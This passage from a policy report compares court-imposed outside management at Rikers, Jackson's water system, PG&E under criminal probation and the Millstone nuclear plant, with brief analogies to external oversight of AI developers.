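On 13 May 2025 she announced a compromise, a "remediation manager" with a receiver's powers over the 18 provisions the city had violated. The city asked her to reconsider, and she refused in October, according to Queens Eagle's *Federal judge refuses city’s request to review Rikers receivership order* (2025). The final terms appeared on 18 December in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Order Concerning Revision of Proposed Remediation Manager Appointment Order* (2025).

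The manager can use any of the commissioner's legal powers that he needs to make the city comply with those 18 provisions. The monitor could recommend that the department rewrite its rules on force, move guards to understaffed housing areas, discipline a violent officer or repair broken cell doors. The manager can do these things himself or order the commissioner to do them. Like California's prison medical receiver, he can also hire and fire staff, buy equipment and ask the judge to override a law or contract that hinders compliance.

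Martin had always had some power, because the decree required his approval for some of the department's plans. This was of little use, since the department's main fault was that it did not carry out its plans. He keeps that power, and it now covers the manager's plans too, although the manager can ask the judge to overrule him.

The commissioner kept the job, all authority in areas unrelated to the 18 provisions, and the main responsibility for the rest of the court's orders. The manager cannot dismiss the commissioner, and he cannot sign or cancel a union contract on his own. If he needs more money than the department's budget allows, he must first raise it with the commissioner, the mayor's budget office and the city council's finance staff, and can then ask the judge for a hearing. If he and the commissioner disagree about who controls something connected with the 18 provisions, the manager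 decides.

The monitor stayed on, and he now reports on the manager's work as well as the department's. The manager also files reports, but they do not count as an assessment of compliance. That division would suit an AI developer under outside control, because the person deciding whether to release a model would not also certify that the decision met the court's order.

The manager's authority over a provision ends within 60 days after the monitor finds substantial compliance with it in two consecutive six-monthly reports, unless the judge extends that authority. She can restore it if the department falls out of compliance. In May 2025 Swain aimed for compliance with all 18 provisions within three years, but by December the target was seven.

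### Rikers in 2026

Swain chose Nicholas Deml, a former head of Vermont's prisons who had earlier worked for the CIA. She named him on 27 January 2026 in an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026), and told him and the city to discuss his budget, staff and starting date before she formally appointed him.

Deml had friendlier city leaders to work with than he might have had a year earlier. Mayor Eric Adams had opposed a federal takeover. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, appointed Stanley Richards, a former Rikers prisoner, as commissioner, and Richards pledged to work closely with Deml, according to AP's *New York’s new jails boss once served time in a cell block* (2026).

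Deml filed his first action plan as Nunez Remediation Manager (2026) on 14 July, fourteen months after Swain decided to appoint one. He promised to collaborate where possible but to use his full authority if necessary. In the Legal Aid Society's *Legal Aid and Emery Celli Respond* (2026), the prisoners' lawyers called the jails "untenably dangerous and dysfunctional" and encouraged him to keep issuing concrete requirements.

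The monitor at first praised the new leaders, though violence remained high (Kaye, *New Rikers leadership earns praise, but violence persists, report says*). But in September he wrote to Swain that the department was actively trying to "evade transparency" (Kost, 2026, *NYC jail reform seemed on track*). He and his deputy also complained that officials were rushing out some plans while others stalled. He also objected to a recent directive to senior officials (Kaye, *Rikers monitor rips DOC leadership over ‘grave concerns’ about transparency*). Around the start of October he reported that the department "remains in a state of crisis" (quoted in Kost, 2026, *Mamdani names re-entry specialist as chair of Rikers oversight board*).

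Deml had been in the job for less than a year, so it is too early to judge him by these complaints. But they suggest that appointing a manager does not by itself end the struggle over information. The department still employs the people who write the reports and keep the records, and even with unlimited access, a new manager has to learn which files matter.

The jails may also move. City law requires those on Rikers to close by 2027, but Mamdani considers that deadline practically impossible to meet. He presented a new plan for closing them on 20 November 2026, according to NPR's *New York City unveils a bold plan to move its jails* (2026). Deml's authority covers the department, not just the island, so he or a successor may have to continue the reforms in new buildings.

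### Three months in Jackson

The failure of Jackson's O.B. Curtis treatment plant left thousands of people with little or no water for 48 days, according to SuperTalk's *Federal judge approves placing third party water manager over Jackson sewer system*. Cain writes in *The City of Jackson’s Water Takeover* that flooding and broken equipment left roughly 150,000 residents without reliable drinking water.

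Jackson and the federal government agreed on who would run the water system before the government sued. The city council approved the terms on 17 November 2022, according to Our Tupelo's *DOJ order details third party role over Jackson water*. On 29 November the government sued the city under the Safe Drinking Water Act and, with the city's consent, filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Enter Interim Stipulated Order* (2022). Judge Henry Wingate issued the order the same day. The order, which works much like a consent decree, named Ted Henifin as interim third-party manager and paused the lawsuit for six months. Henifin had run a large sanitation district in Virginia for sixteen years.

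Jackson's consent removed nearly every step that had taken time in New York. Nobody had to prove a violation, wait for the city to disobey a series of orders or argue about contempt. The parties brought the judge a named candidate, whereas Swain needed more than eight months after her decision to settle the manager's terms and find one. Wingate also did not have to satisfy the statute that restricts court orders about prisons.

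The emergency helps explain Jackson's consent. New York's officials could always point to a new commissioner or plan, and most New Yorkers never see inside a jail. In Jackson, the failure affected people's water at home, and the mayor and council had no quick remedy of their own.

Jackson's route was slower than those three months suggest. The city had failed to comply with earlier enforcement by the Environmental Protection Agency. A separate federal case about its sewers dated from 2012 and had produced a consent decree. The city was still failing to meet that decree a decade later, according to the recitals in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *The United States of America et al v. The City of Jackson*. The council voted in late June 2023 to give Henifin the sewers too, and he took them over about three months later, on 30 September. Until the city agreed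 to give up control, the sewer case had followed a timetable much like that of Rikers.

### Henifin's powers and the money behind them

The order put Henifin in charge of operating the drinking water system and the office that bills customers, and gave him a list of priority projects. He formed a company, JXN Water, with a fairly small staff to handle contracts, finances and communications. It hired Jacobs Solutions, a large engineering firm, to run the two treatment plants and used smaller firms to repair pipes, according to Jackson Advocate's *Wingate gives go ahead to Henifin on city sewer cleanup*. Henifin could use contractors instead of the city's workforce, but Deml can't do the same because a jail manager has to work mostly through the guards already there. A receiver with power over an AI developer's deployment decisions would probably be closer to Deml's position, because few outsiders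 know how to operate the company's models.

Henifin had less complete control over prices. He could seek and argue for a rate increase, but in the dispute that came to a head in 2026 the decision was Wingate's. The court also supervised his office's professional budget. JXN Water had to ask the judge for any change, as it did in its *Agreed Motion to Amend Professional Budget* (2023).

He also had money, which California's prison receiver had to fight for. JXN Water received $150 million in federal subsidies, according to the Star Herald's *Judge wants both*. By early 2026 that support was running out and the utility was losing $1.2 million a month. Congress had allocated another $54 million, but it had not arrived. Henifin said he would have to delay some payments to Jacobs, his main contractor, to cover a debt payment for the city. An outside manager who can't pay his main contractor on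 time is in a weak position, however much authority the court order gives him.

The evidence on results is mixed. By 2026 Jackson's politicians were arguing about bills and who should own or run the system rather than about dry taps, which is indirect evidence that the water supply had become steadier. When Henifin took over the sewers in 2023, there were about 215 overflows, by his own count in the Magnolia Tribune. Billing was still poor after more than three years under his management, with about 4,000 properties lacking a meter and customers owing more than $74 million. Much of that failure began under the city, but Henifin had controlled the billing office long enough to be responsible for some of it.

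### Rates, openness and who gets the system back

Henifin and the city argued for a year over his request to raise rates by 12 percent, or about $9 a month for the average customer. One in four Jackson residents lives in poverty. Mayor John Horhn wanted JXN Water to collect unpaid bills and use the delayed federal funds before it raised rates. Wingate let the city do its own financial review, then complained that the city's expert had spent most of his time on rubbish collection fees, which were unrelated to the rate increase.

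He approved the increase on 23 February 2026 as "a survival measure", according to Magnolia Tribune's *Wingate allows JXN Water to raise rates by 12%* (2026). But he also adopted several of the city's ideas, telling JXN Water to find and bill unmetered properties, pursue large commercial debtors, open an office where customers could complain in person, and publish a sample bill explaining each charge. *Judge wants both* describes him as the "acting chief executive officer" of the water system, which was fair that day, since a judge who appoints a manager to avoid running an institution can still end up making operating decisions like these.

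Residents had little say in this. In May 2025 community groups asked the court to change the 2022 order (Center for Constitutional Rights, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Intervenors-Plaintiffs’ Motion*, 2025), and the federal government opposed them. Critics questioned how Henifin had spent the federal subsidies, and Wingate announced a forensic analysis of JXN Water's spending. Offiah's *The Mississippi Legislature Should Stop Playing Politics With Jackson’s Water* (2026) was still calling for accountability and transparency on 25 November 2026.

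On 4 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Americans have no constitutional right to clean drinking water or to accurate information from public officials (Marion 2026, *Mississippians Have No Constitutional Right to Clean Drinking Water*), so the Constitution will not help the residents much. The federal government's case did not need such a right, because it relied on the Safe Drinking Water Act.

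The return of control has caused the widest dispute. Henifin's tenure ends in 2027. In April 2026 Mississippi's governor signed a law giving the water and sewer systems to a regional authority. Jackson's mayor would appoint three of its nine voting members and choose a fourth jointly with the governor. The city, which owns the systems and carries their debts, objected that only the federal court could decide what happened next. On 30 April Wingate temporarily barred the new authority from doing anything except seating its members (Magnolia Tribune, *Federal judge temporarily blocks new Metro Jackson Water Authority*, 2026). He wanted Henifin to negotiate a transition plan with the city's input. After reading further arguments, he declined to block the whole law and issued a narrower protective order (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2026).

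By late November 2026, Henifin's own proposals had not ended the argument over who would succeed him. In September, JXN Water suggested that Jackson sell both systems (Rozier, 2026, *Receiver in charge of turning around Jackson's water system*). In October, its transition plan recommended a public authority (Howell, 2026, *JXN Water releases water system transition plan*). The two proposals could fit together if the authority bought the systems.

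### Agreeing to obey and agreeing to hand over control

| System | Starting point | Outside manager | Time between them | City's view of giving up control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rikers jails | Consent decree, October 2015 | Chosen January 2026 | 10 years 3 months | Opposed |
| Jackson sewers | Lawsuit, 2012 | September 2023 | About 11 years | Agreed in June 2023 |
| Jackson drinking water | Plant failure, August 2022 | November 2022 | 3 months | Agreed on 17 November 2022 |

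New York consented to the decree, three further orders and the action plan, but each agreement left the city's own officials in charge of carrying it out. Jackson had earlier done the same with its sewers. It later got a manager quickly for both its water and its sewers because it agreed to let someone else run them. An AI developer that accepts an outside monitor after an accident has so far done only what New York did in 2015, and the failures a monitor documents can continue for years.

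Three systems in two cities cannot prove that consent was the deciding factor. Jackson also had an offer of federal money and a willing candidate, and the law on prison orders slowed New York down. Jackson's sewers are the best evidence that consent was decisive, because the city, judge and manager were the same as in the water case. But Henifin had already run the water system for ten months when he took over the sewers, which must have made the decision easier.

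An AI accident might not produce the same pressure to agree. In Jackson, nobody could argue about whether water was coming out of the tap, but an AI developer could dispute whether its model caused the harm, whether it had already fixed the fault, and whether competitors' models were any safer. Each argument could take months, and by then the company might be selling a newer model.

The fast route also had a drawback. Swain's Rikers order, which took years to reach, contains detailed rules for returning power to the city one provision at a time. Jackson's council, under an earlier mayor, approved an arrangement that was supposed to last a year. Four years later, the city was in court trying to influence who would get its water system next. A developer's board that agreed to an outside manager in the weeks after a disaster would have good reason to settle, before signing, how the arrangement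 would end.

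## PG&E: a criminal court sets safety terms for a private power company

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest privately owned utility in the United States, was on criminal probation from January 2017 to January 2022. For most of that time, a federal judge used the terms of probation to try to stop its power lines from starting wildfires. PG&E's probation had a fixed end date, whereas Jackson's leaders had accepted an outside manager without settling how his tenure would end. The probation expired while the judge still thought the company was a danger to the public.

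The judge most wanted to influence PG&E's decisions about when to cut power to a line that might start a fire. These are fairly similar to an AI developer's decision to withdraw a model, because people rely on the service and some of them may be harmed when it stops.

### From a gas explosion to trees and wires

In 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and injuring 58. In August 2016 a jury convicted the company on five counts of knowingly breaking pipeline safety rules and one of obstructing the federal investigation. The judge was Thelton Henderson, who had put California's prison medical care under a receiver. According to the *Petition for Summons for Offender Under Supervision* (2019), he sentenced PG&E on 26 January 2017 to five years' probation and a $3 million fine. The company had to avoid further crimes, set up an ethics programme and cooperate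 with an outside monitor. Both the fine and the length of probation were the legal maximum. Henderson then retired, and the case passed to Judge William Alsup.

Probation gives a judge more freedom than an injunction does. A jury had already convicted PG&E, and Alsup could propose new conditions himself instead of waiting for a plaintiff to ask. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States's Response to Court's Order to Show Cause* (2019) explains that a judge can hold a hearing and change the conditions at any time, even if circumstances haven't changed since sentencing. A condition doesn't have to concern the original crime if it is reasonably related to a purpose such as protecting the public. Alsup could therefore set conditions about trees and power lines, even though the conviction was over a gas pipeline.

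The Ninth Circuit requires that the facts in the record support each condition and that the condition restrict the offender no more than reasonably necessary. It struck down an order that barred a man from using the internet without permission, because all he had done online was insult some of his fraud victims.

Probation is weaker than receivership because the company's managers keep all their powers. Alsup could instruct PG&E's executives, but no one he appointed could hire tree crews or switch off a line. If PG&E broke a condition, he could tighten the terms or sentence the company again, but he couldn't jail it, and Henderson had already imposed the largest fine available.

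### The plan to switch off unsafe lines

Power lines usually start fires when a tree or branch falls on them in high wind, making the bare wires touch and drop sparks and molten metal onto dry grass. In October 2017, PG&E's equipment started 17 of the 21 major fires in the wine country north of San Francisco, and those 17 killed 22 people. In November 2018, the Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed the town of Paradise. A worn hook on a PG&E transmission tower had broken, and a tree had fallen on another PG&E line nearby. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out these findings in its *Order Modifying Conditions of Probation* (2020). PG&E agreed to plead guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over the Camp Fire.

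On 9 January 2019 Alsup proposed three new conditions in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order to Show Cause* (2019):

- Before the fire season began on 21 June, PG&E would reinspect its whole grid, repair weak equipment, and cut back or remove every tree that could fall on a line in high wind, including trees that state law allowed to stand.
- It would rate each segment of the grid for safety at different wind speeds, and a qualified engineer would certify each rating under oath.
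- It would send electricity only through segments rated safe for the wind at that moment. In deciding what was safe, it could not consider profits, customers' inconvenience or the reliability of service.

Alsup wanted PG&E to cause no wildfires in 2019. Under his plan, PG&E's engineers, rather than the judge, would assess individual power lines, and the monitor would check a sample of their work. A court could similarly forbid an AI developer to use a model for any purpose that a named engineer had not certified as safe. But Alsup's plan also settled a question of policy by forbidding PG&E to weigh the danger of fire against people's need for electricity, and this drew most of the objections.

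PG&E answered two weeks later in its *Response to Order to Show Cause* (2019). It had nearly 100,000 miles of overhead line and estimated that it would have to remove more than 100 million trees. Finishing by June would take more than 650,000 full-time workers, and the work could cost $75 billion to $150 billion. Raising even the lower sum in one year would require a rate increase of more than five times what customers were paying.

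These estimates came from PG&E, which would have had to do the work, and they assumed that it would clear the entire grid in about five months. PG&E described the plan as a choice between clearing trees and cutting power. If so, it could have spent much less by accepting more blackouts. But the order, read literally, required the tree work in any case, and PG&E was surely right that the necessary workforce did not exist. Even after a large expansion, it had about 5,000 tree-trimmers under contract in 2020.

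The company's argument about blackouts was stronger. Cutting power can kill people by disabling medical equipment, water pumps, traffic signals and emergency communications. Switching off major transmission lines without coordination could black out parts of other western states. PG&E also argued that Congress and California had given these decisions to expert regulators, and that a court could not use probation to bypass those regulators. Appeals courts had struck down probation terms that ordered deportation or suspended a driving licence, because the law left those decisions to other officials.

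Even the prosecutors who had won PG&E's conviction told the judge that the record did not justify his conditions as drafted and that they could not say whether the plan was feasible. They suggested that the monitor consult the regulators and draft workable conditions.

The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), asked Alsup not to intervene. Its lawyers claimed "exclusive jurisdiction" over the safety and reliability of the electric system, according to NBC Bay Area's *Judge's Ruling Hampers Plan for Regulating PG&E Power Shutdowns*. The CPUC was already writing rules on power shut-offs and thought utilities should use shut-offs selectively. Lawyers for the counties that burned in 2017 supported the judge. PG&E had considered cutting power before the Camp Fire but decided against it. Critics feared the CPUC's process would take years.

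### The conditions PG&E accepted

Alsup imposed no terms at the hearing on 30 January. On 5 March he replaced the plan with a shorter list and left the question of shut-offs for later, as Reorg (2019) reported. He adopted the list at a hearing on 2 April. It required PG&E to obey the laws on clearing vegetation, meet the targets in its own wildfire plan, keep accurate records, and pay for enough staff and contractors to do the work. The monitor had to make regular, unannounced inspections. PG&E could not pay dividends until it complied with the vegetation laws. Its target for that year was about 375,000 trees, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Tells PG&E to Hold Dividends to Pay to Help Reduce* (2019), less than 1% of the 100 million in its January estimate.

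These terms met much less resistance because they mostly repeated duties that PG&E already had. The prosecutors did not object to them, and the CPUC did not object to the terms on trees and records. PG&E complained that perfect compliance was impossible with tens of millions of trees near its lines, and asked Alsup to find a breach only where a state regulator had found one first. He did not write that limit into the conditions, so a missed tree could now put PG&E in breach of its federal probation as well as state law. The ban on dividends had little effect at first because the company had filed for bankruptcy and had already stopped paying them.

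Alsup urged PG&E to cut power in dangerous winds but did not order it to. The company cut power eight times in 2019. Its crews then found 365 trees and limbs on the lines, and PG&E estimated that 291 of them would probably have caused sparks if the power had been on. No one died and no home burned that season in a fire started by the company's distribution lines, the lower wires that run within reach of trees.

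Alsup deserves some credit for this, but probably not all of it. PG&E already had a shut-off plan when he made his January proposal, and the CPUC had opened its proceeding on shut-offs a month earlier. The Camp Fire was also a strong reason to act, even without pressure from a judge.

### What the monitor found

The monitor was Mark Filip, a Chicago lawyer and retired federal judge. His team was originally assigned to monitor PG&E's gas transmission and safety culture, according to KQED. After the 2017 fires, the judge, the company and the prosecutors agreed to add its electrical distribution. The team included technical experts but did not try to determine what caused the fires. Filip could inspect, question staff and report to the judge, but he could not overrule the CPUC on gas pipelines or make PG&E act against its regulators' instructions.

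In 2019 the monitor's team walked more than 550 miles of line in areas of high fire danger. On stretches where PG&E had just finished its "enhanced" inspections, they found 3,280 risky trees that its contractors had missed. Fifteen of the hazards were urgent, threatening lives or serious damage. One tree's leaves had burn marks from touching a live wire, though contractors had reported trimming it months before. It was one of ten trees that PG&E's records wrongly showed as finished. PG&E fixed the urgent hazards once the monitor reported them.

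Field inspections were more useful than another review of paperwork. PG&E had often answered Alsup's questions by producing inspection records, which he came to regard as a "courtroom prop". A transmission tower had passed three inspections in 2019 before a cable came loose there and apparently started the Kincade Fire. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a field inspection would be having an assessor rerun safety tests on the actual model instead of reading the company's summary of them.

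Inspections alone could not make up for decades of neglect. PG&E told the court in early 2020 that it could not certify perfect compliance. About 22,000 trees it had identified as hazardous were still standing, and Alsup thought the company would take close to ten years to comply with state law. That December he cited a new report in which the monitor found that PG&E was still letting trees threaten its lines in violation of that law, according to Claims Journal (2020).

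### A second set of orders

On 29 April 2020 Alsup imposed stricter terms. PG&E had to hire enough inspectors of its own to check its contractors' work, record the age of every part on every transmission tower and line, and film every tower inspection. Contractors who inspected towers had to carry enough insurance to cover the public's losses from a fire they failed to prevent.

PG&E argued that the terms would undermine wildfire safety, and Alsup put them on hold. The company, the monitor and the prosecutors then proposed replacements, which they discussed in their *Joint Supplemental Brief of PG&E, Federal Monitor and United States Government* (2020). Alsup approved the replacements in August. Courthouse News reported that they were far less strict. For example, PG&E had to track the age of parts only in areas of high fire danger, and begin replacing tower parts at risk of failing within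 90 days.

The terms eventually required PG&E to employ at least 30 tree inspectors of its own. Its contractors had more than 1,000, and Alsup later regretted not requiring PG&E to hire more.

Judge Alsup had also considered allowing bonuses only for supervisors and executives who met safety goals (Alsup, 2020). In April he recommended the idea to state officials instead of ordering it, noting that PG&E had met only 46 of its 53 safety targets the year before.

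### Whether nearby trees should count

On 27 September 2020 a pine fell on a PG&E line in Shasta County and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people and destroyed 204 buildings. PG&E admitted that someone might have marked the tree for removal earlier. Alsup then learned that PG&E did not consider uncleared trees when it chose which lines to switch off, although its computer model used wind speed, ground moisture and past fires, among other things. He called the omission "shocking", according to Local News Matters. He also learned that PG&E had loosened its shut-off criteria after customers complained about the 2019 blackouts.

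In December 2020, Judge Alsup proposed that PG&E consider uncleared trees when deciding where to shut off power. At a hearing in February 2021, the company offered to count only trees in its two most urgent categories. Alsup responded with a broader test based on the approximate number of trees tall enough to hit a line, whether or not they were healthy. PG&E accepted it later that month, although California officials warned that longer and wider blackouts would cause other harm.

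It was unclear how many more blackouts the rule would cause. RCRC, an association of rural counties, cited an estimate that their frequency could double. One study put the increase at 55 percent over the decade to 2020, but PG&E had no shut-off programme for most of that time. Alsup asked for a comparison with what had actually happened. According to Courthouse News, the new estimates showed that the rule would have cut the number of shut-offs in 2019 from eight to five. The number in 2020 would have stayed the same, but six of the shut-offs would have affected 12 percent more customers.

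On 29 April 2021 Alsup recommended the tree test but did not require it, and PG&E adopted it. On 20 May the company told the CPUC that blackouts in some counties could become three times as frequent and three times as long. The CPUC could have tried to forbid the change but instead asked for more information. The August draft of the CPUC's *Resolution M-4856* (2021) required PG&E to warn the customers likely to be affected, coordinate with emergency services and report on the results. PG&E replied that its new model made it impossible to isolate the effect of the trees, and the draft required it to provide its best estimate.

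The regulator had claimed exclusive jurisdiction in 2019, but two years later it was managing the consequences of a judge's advice. PG&E could still change the criteria without the judge's permission, because he had not ordered the company to adopt them.

### Alsup's final assessment

Alsup issued the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* on 19 January 2022, six days before the probation ended. While on probation, PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires, which burned nearly 1.5 million acres and 23,956 buildings and killed 113 people. Alsup wrote that the court had tried to rehabilitate the company but that he "must acknowledge failure". He estimated that PG&E was at least seven years from catching up on its tree work.

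Most of the deaths and building losses came before the court set any terms on wildfires, so the two totals are a poor measure of what those terms achieved. By Alsup's earlier figures, the fires of 2017 and 2018 burned 22,049 of the buildings and killed 107 of the people. About 1,900 of the buildings burned and six of the people died in the years after he adopted the first wildfire conditions. The drop doesn't prove that probation worked, because weather and luck affect such numbers and both the company and the state were also making changes.

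The burned acreage is different because it includes the Dixie Fire of July 2021, the second largest in California's history, which was better evidence for Alsup's pessimism. Two customers on a ten-mile line lost power at dawn. PG&E took more than five hours to get anyone there and over four more to reach the fault, and it left the line on throughout. Meanwhile, a fallen tree leaning against a live wire slowly heated until it burst into flames. Switching off the line would have inconvenienced nobody, because the two customers had already lost power and the only other customer was a railroad whose signals had batteries. While the fire was still burning, PG&E announced new settings that cut power faster after a disturbance. Alsup believed these settings would have prevented the fire. The shut-off rules he had fought over for two years dealt with windstorms, but the Dixie Fire began with a fault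 on a clear day.

PG&E claimed that its grid was "fundamentally safer" than in 2017. The company was spending $1.4 billion a year on tree work, up from $400 million, according to KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'*. The higher spending is weak evidence of safety because contractors sometimes report work they have not done.

Some fire victims wanted a longer probation, but Alsup thought the closest precedent ruled out more than five years. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States's Response to Court's Request for Briefing* (2019), prosecutors had argued against an extension, although they considered the law unsettled. ABC10 reported that Alsup invited them to request one anyway at a hearing on 3 January 2022, and that they declined. In Claims Journal's *PG&E's Criminal Probation to End Amid Ongoing Safety Worries* (2022), Catherine Sandoval,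 a former CPUC commissioner, called PG&E the ideal test case and criticised the prosecutors for not seeking an extension. Without a request from them, Alsup let the probation expire.

### Did the judge see more than the regulator?

Alsup's defenders can point to several facts that he brought out earlier or more forcefully than the CPUC did. In January 2019 he tentatively identified trees and limbs falling on distribution lines as the most common cause of PG&E's large fires, and prosecutors agreed that this had caused more than half of them. The CPUC's *Order Instituting Investigation and Order to Show Cause* (2019) opened the commission's formal investigation of the company's role in the 2017 fires only on 27 June 2019, months after Alsup had begun questioning the company. He could demand written answers within days and hear witnesses under oath, and the monitor could check the answers in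 the field.

State officials knew about the problem. CAL FIRE, the state fire agency, had investigated the causes of the fires, and regulators sent PG&E more than 40 notices of clearance violations in 2019. The judge complained that PG&E faced no fines for such violations. He and the monitor mainly added verification, by finding out whether crews had really cut the trees and what the company had left out of its shut-off model.

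The judge's critics have a good case about his authority. He proposed binding shut-off rules in 2019 and again in 2020 but never imposed them, so no appeals court decided whether he could. He also withdrew most of his April 2020 demands. He came to believe that PG&E should be split into at least two companies and that the law should restrict its outsourcing, but he left both ideas to others. His doubts about imposing rules were reasonable, since a mistake could have left hospitals without power and neither he nor the monitor ran the grid.

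An AI developer on probation would have a weaker argument than PG&E did that an expert regulator was already in charge, because no American agency has power over AI models as broad as the California Public Utilities Commission's power over electricity. But prosecutors would first have to convict the developer of a crime, and the judge could supervise it for at most about five years.

PG&E adopted Alsup's ideas on shut-offs both times without being ordered to, which suggests that a judge can influence a company's operating decisions through questions and publicity. But in 2019 the change didn't last, because PG&E loosened its criteria after customers complained. Alsup learned of this only later, and the Zogg Fire followed. If the shut-off programme had been a condition of probation, PG&E would have risked breaching that condition by weakening the programme on its own.

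## Millstone: a nuclear plant that needed outside verification before restart

By the end of March 1996, all three reactors at the Millstone nuclear plant in Waterford, Connecticut, were shut down. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, would not let the owner restart them until outside contractors had checked its repairs and its treatment of workers who reported safety problems. One reactor stayed off for 27 months, another for more than three years, and the third never ran again. Judge Alsup's 2019 plan for PG&E was similar, in that no line could carry electricity until an engineer had certified it, but he never imposed it.

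### Reactors that no longer matched their licences

A reactor's licence is based on a detailed description of the plant and of how its safety systems would cope with an accident. The owner has to keep the equipment, the procedures and that description consistent. Otherwise, nobody can be sure that the accident calculations apply to the real plant. Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, the Northeast Utilities subsidiary that held Millstone's licences, had let inconsistencies build up for years.

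In August 1995 the NRC received a petition to shut down Unit 1 over the way the company handled and cooled its used fuel. The company shut the reactor down on 4 November for a refuelling that was supposed to take 50 days. NRC investigators then found that workers had been unloading the fuel sooner after shutdown than the safety analysis allowed. In February 1996 the company's own inquiry blamed managers for repeatedly failing to correct known weaknesses and warned that the other two reactors might have similar faults.

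By then Unit 2 was also shut down, because debris could have clogged valves in its emergency cooling system after an accident. Unit 3 was still running at full power in early March. The NRC had no record of comparable defects there, but a special inspection soon found some. The company shut Unit 3 down on 30 March over valves that had not met NRC requirements since the reactor started running more than ten years earlier. The company had also left plastic shipping plugs in instruments at Units 2 and 3 instead of replacing them with steel ones, as the manufacturer had instructed.

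By July 1996 the company had counted 1,187 discrepancies at Unit 3 and proposed to correct 597 of them before restart, according to an order that the NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson (1996), sent to members of Congress. In its cover letter to the company, the NRC acknowledged signs of weakness in its own oversight of Millstone.

Fear of retaliation may help explain why so many defects lasted so long. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's Implementation* (1996) reports that company reviews since 1991 had found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns. The NRC was receiving an average of 42 allegations a year about Millstone, and took this as a sign that the company's own complaints programme did not work. It had confirmed many of the allegations and penalised the company, but its executive director,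 L. Joseph Callan, acknowledged in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (1998) that the problems had continued.

In June 1996 the NRC moved all three reactors to the most serious category of its watch list. From then on, none of them could run without authorisation from the commissioners who head the agency. Later that year, two orders set out what the company had to do before it could get that authorisation.

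### The August order: checking the repairs

On 8 August the NRC (1996) announced that it would ask the company to commit to an outside inspection and would then issue an order. The two sides met on 12 August, the company sent its commitments the next day, and the NRC made them binding in its first order on 14 August. The company waived its right to a hearing and agreed not to start any reactor without the commissioners' approval. Like the leaders of Jackson, Mississippi, it consented quickly, but it had little to gain by refusing while it needed the NRC's permission to operate.

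Under the order, the company first had to complete its own search for problems at each reactor. An independent team would then examine selected systems to see whether the search had found the problems and whether the repairs worked. The team had to send its findings to the NRC and the company at the same time, so managers could not soften them first. The company had to answer each finding in writing, saying whether it agreed and what it had done. The work had to satisfy the NRC before the reactor could restart.

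The company chose and paid the contractors, subject to the NRC's approval. For Unit 3 it proposed Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm, in December 1996. *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) describes how the NRC tested the firm's independence. Staff checked that neither the firm nor its retirement plan directly owned Northeast Utilities stock or bonds. They interviewed every specialist about financial interests and earlier work on the reactor. The firm could not take or seek other work from Northeast Utilities during the contract, or seek any for 12 months afterwards. The NRC gave conditional approval in April 1997 and final approval in August, after receiving sworn financial statements.

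The NRC also controlled how the firm and the company communicated. Most communication had to be in writing, and NRC staff monitored every contact that was not purely administrative. The Connecticut Nuclear Energy Advisory Council, a state body, could also observe. Callan conceded that these rules made the exchange of technical information slow and inefficient.

Sargent & Lundy examined 15 of Unit 3's 88 most safety-relevant systems in depth. NRC staff picked four, mainly for the risk that a failure would pose. Members of the public drew the other 11 at random, in two groups, from an NRC list. They drew them on 17 July 1997, the day the company declared its own search complete, so managers could not have known which of those 11 to prepare specially. The firm also checked the features that mattered most in an accident for 22 systems, and about 300 past changes to the plant's procedures, drawings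 and settings.

### What the engineers found

The NRC sorted defects into four levels. At Level 1, a safety system could not do its job, and at Level 2, one of its two duplicate sets of equipment could not. At Level 3, the system departed from its licensed design but could still do its job. Level 4 covered minor errors such as arithmetic mistakes and inconsistent drawings.

By 21 May 1998, Sargent & Lundy had reported 18 defects at Level 3, 580 at Level 4 and none at the two serious levels. Callan's successor, William Travers, gave the final Level 3 count as 22 in *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 2* (1999). At Unit 2, a different contractor, Parsons Power Group, found 75 defects at Level 3, 521 at Level 4 and none more serious.

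| Reactor | Off from | Systems checked in depth | Level 3 defects found by contractor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | November 1995 | None | None recorded | Closed permanently |
| Unit 2 | February 1996 | 11 of 63 | 75 | Restarted in spring 1999 |
| Unit 3 | March 1996 | 15 of 88 | 22 | Restarted 30 June 1998 |

The contractors found few important problems, probably because the company had already found most of them. It reported spending about 700,000 hours on its own review of Unit 3, equivalent to 350 people working for a year, and Sargent & Lundy spent another 160,000 hours checking the result. The company had studied its failings since 1991 without correcting them. It may have worked harder this time because it knew that outsiders would check a sample and that the reactor would stay shut down if they found too many problems.

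The NRC's own inspectors also spent about 12,000 hours on Unit 3, partly on a system that Sargent & Lundy was not reviewing in depth. In that system, they found that trapped air might disable pumps needed in an emergency, a problem the company's review had missed. Later analysis satisfied the NRC that the pumps would have worked, but the company still rechecked about 25 systems and found 12 more problems that it had to resolve before restart. NRC staff accepted that systems outside the sample might contain similar defects, but expected any to be minor.

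Travers attributed Unit 2's higher count partly to its age, since an older licence left more room for interpretation. About 20 of the 75 defects were in areas where the company already knew it had problems and was still looking. The remaining 55 or so were still more than twice the number found at Unit 3, even though they came from fewer systems. NRC staff nevertheless described the defects at both reactors as relatively few.

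### The October order: protecting workers who complained

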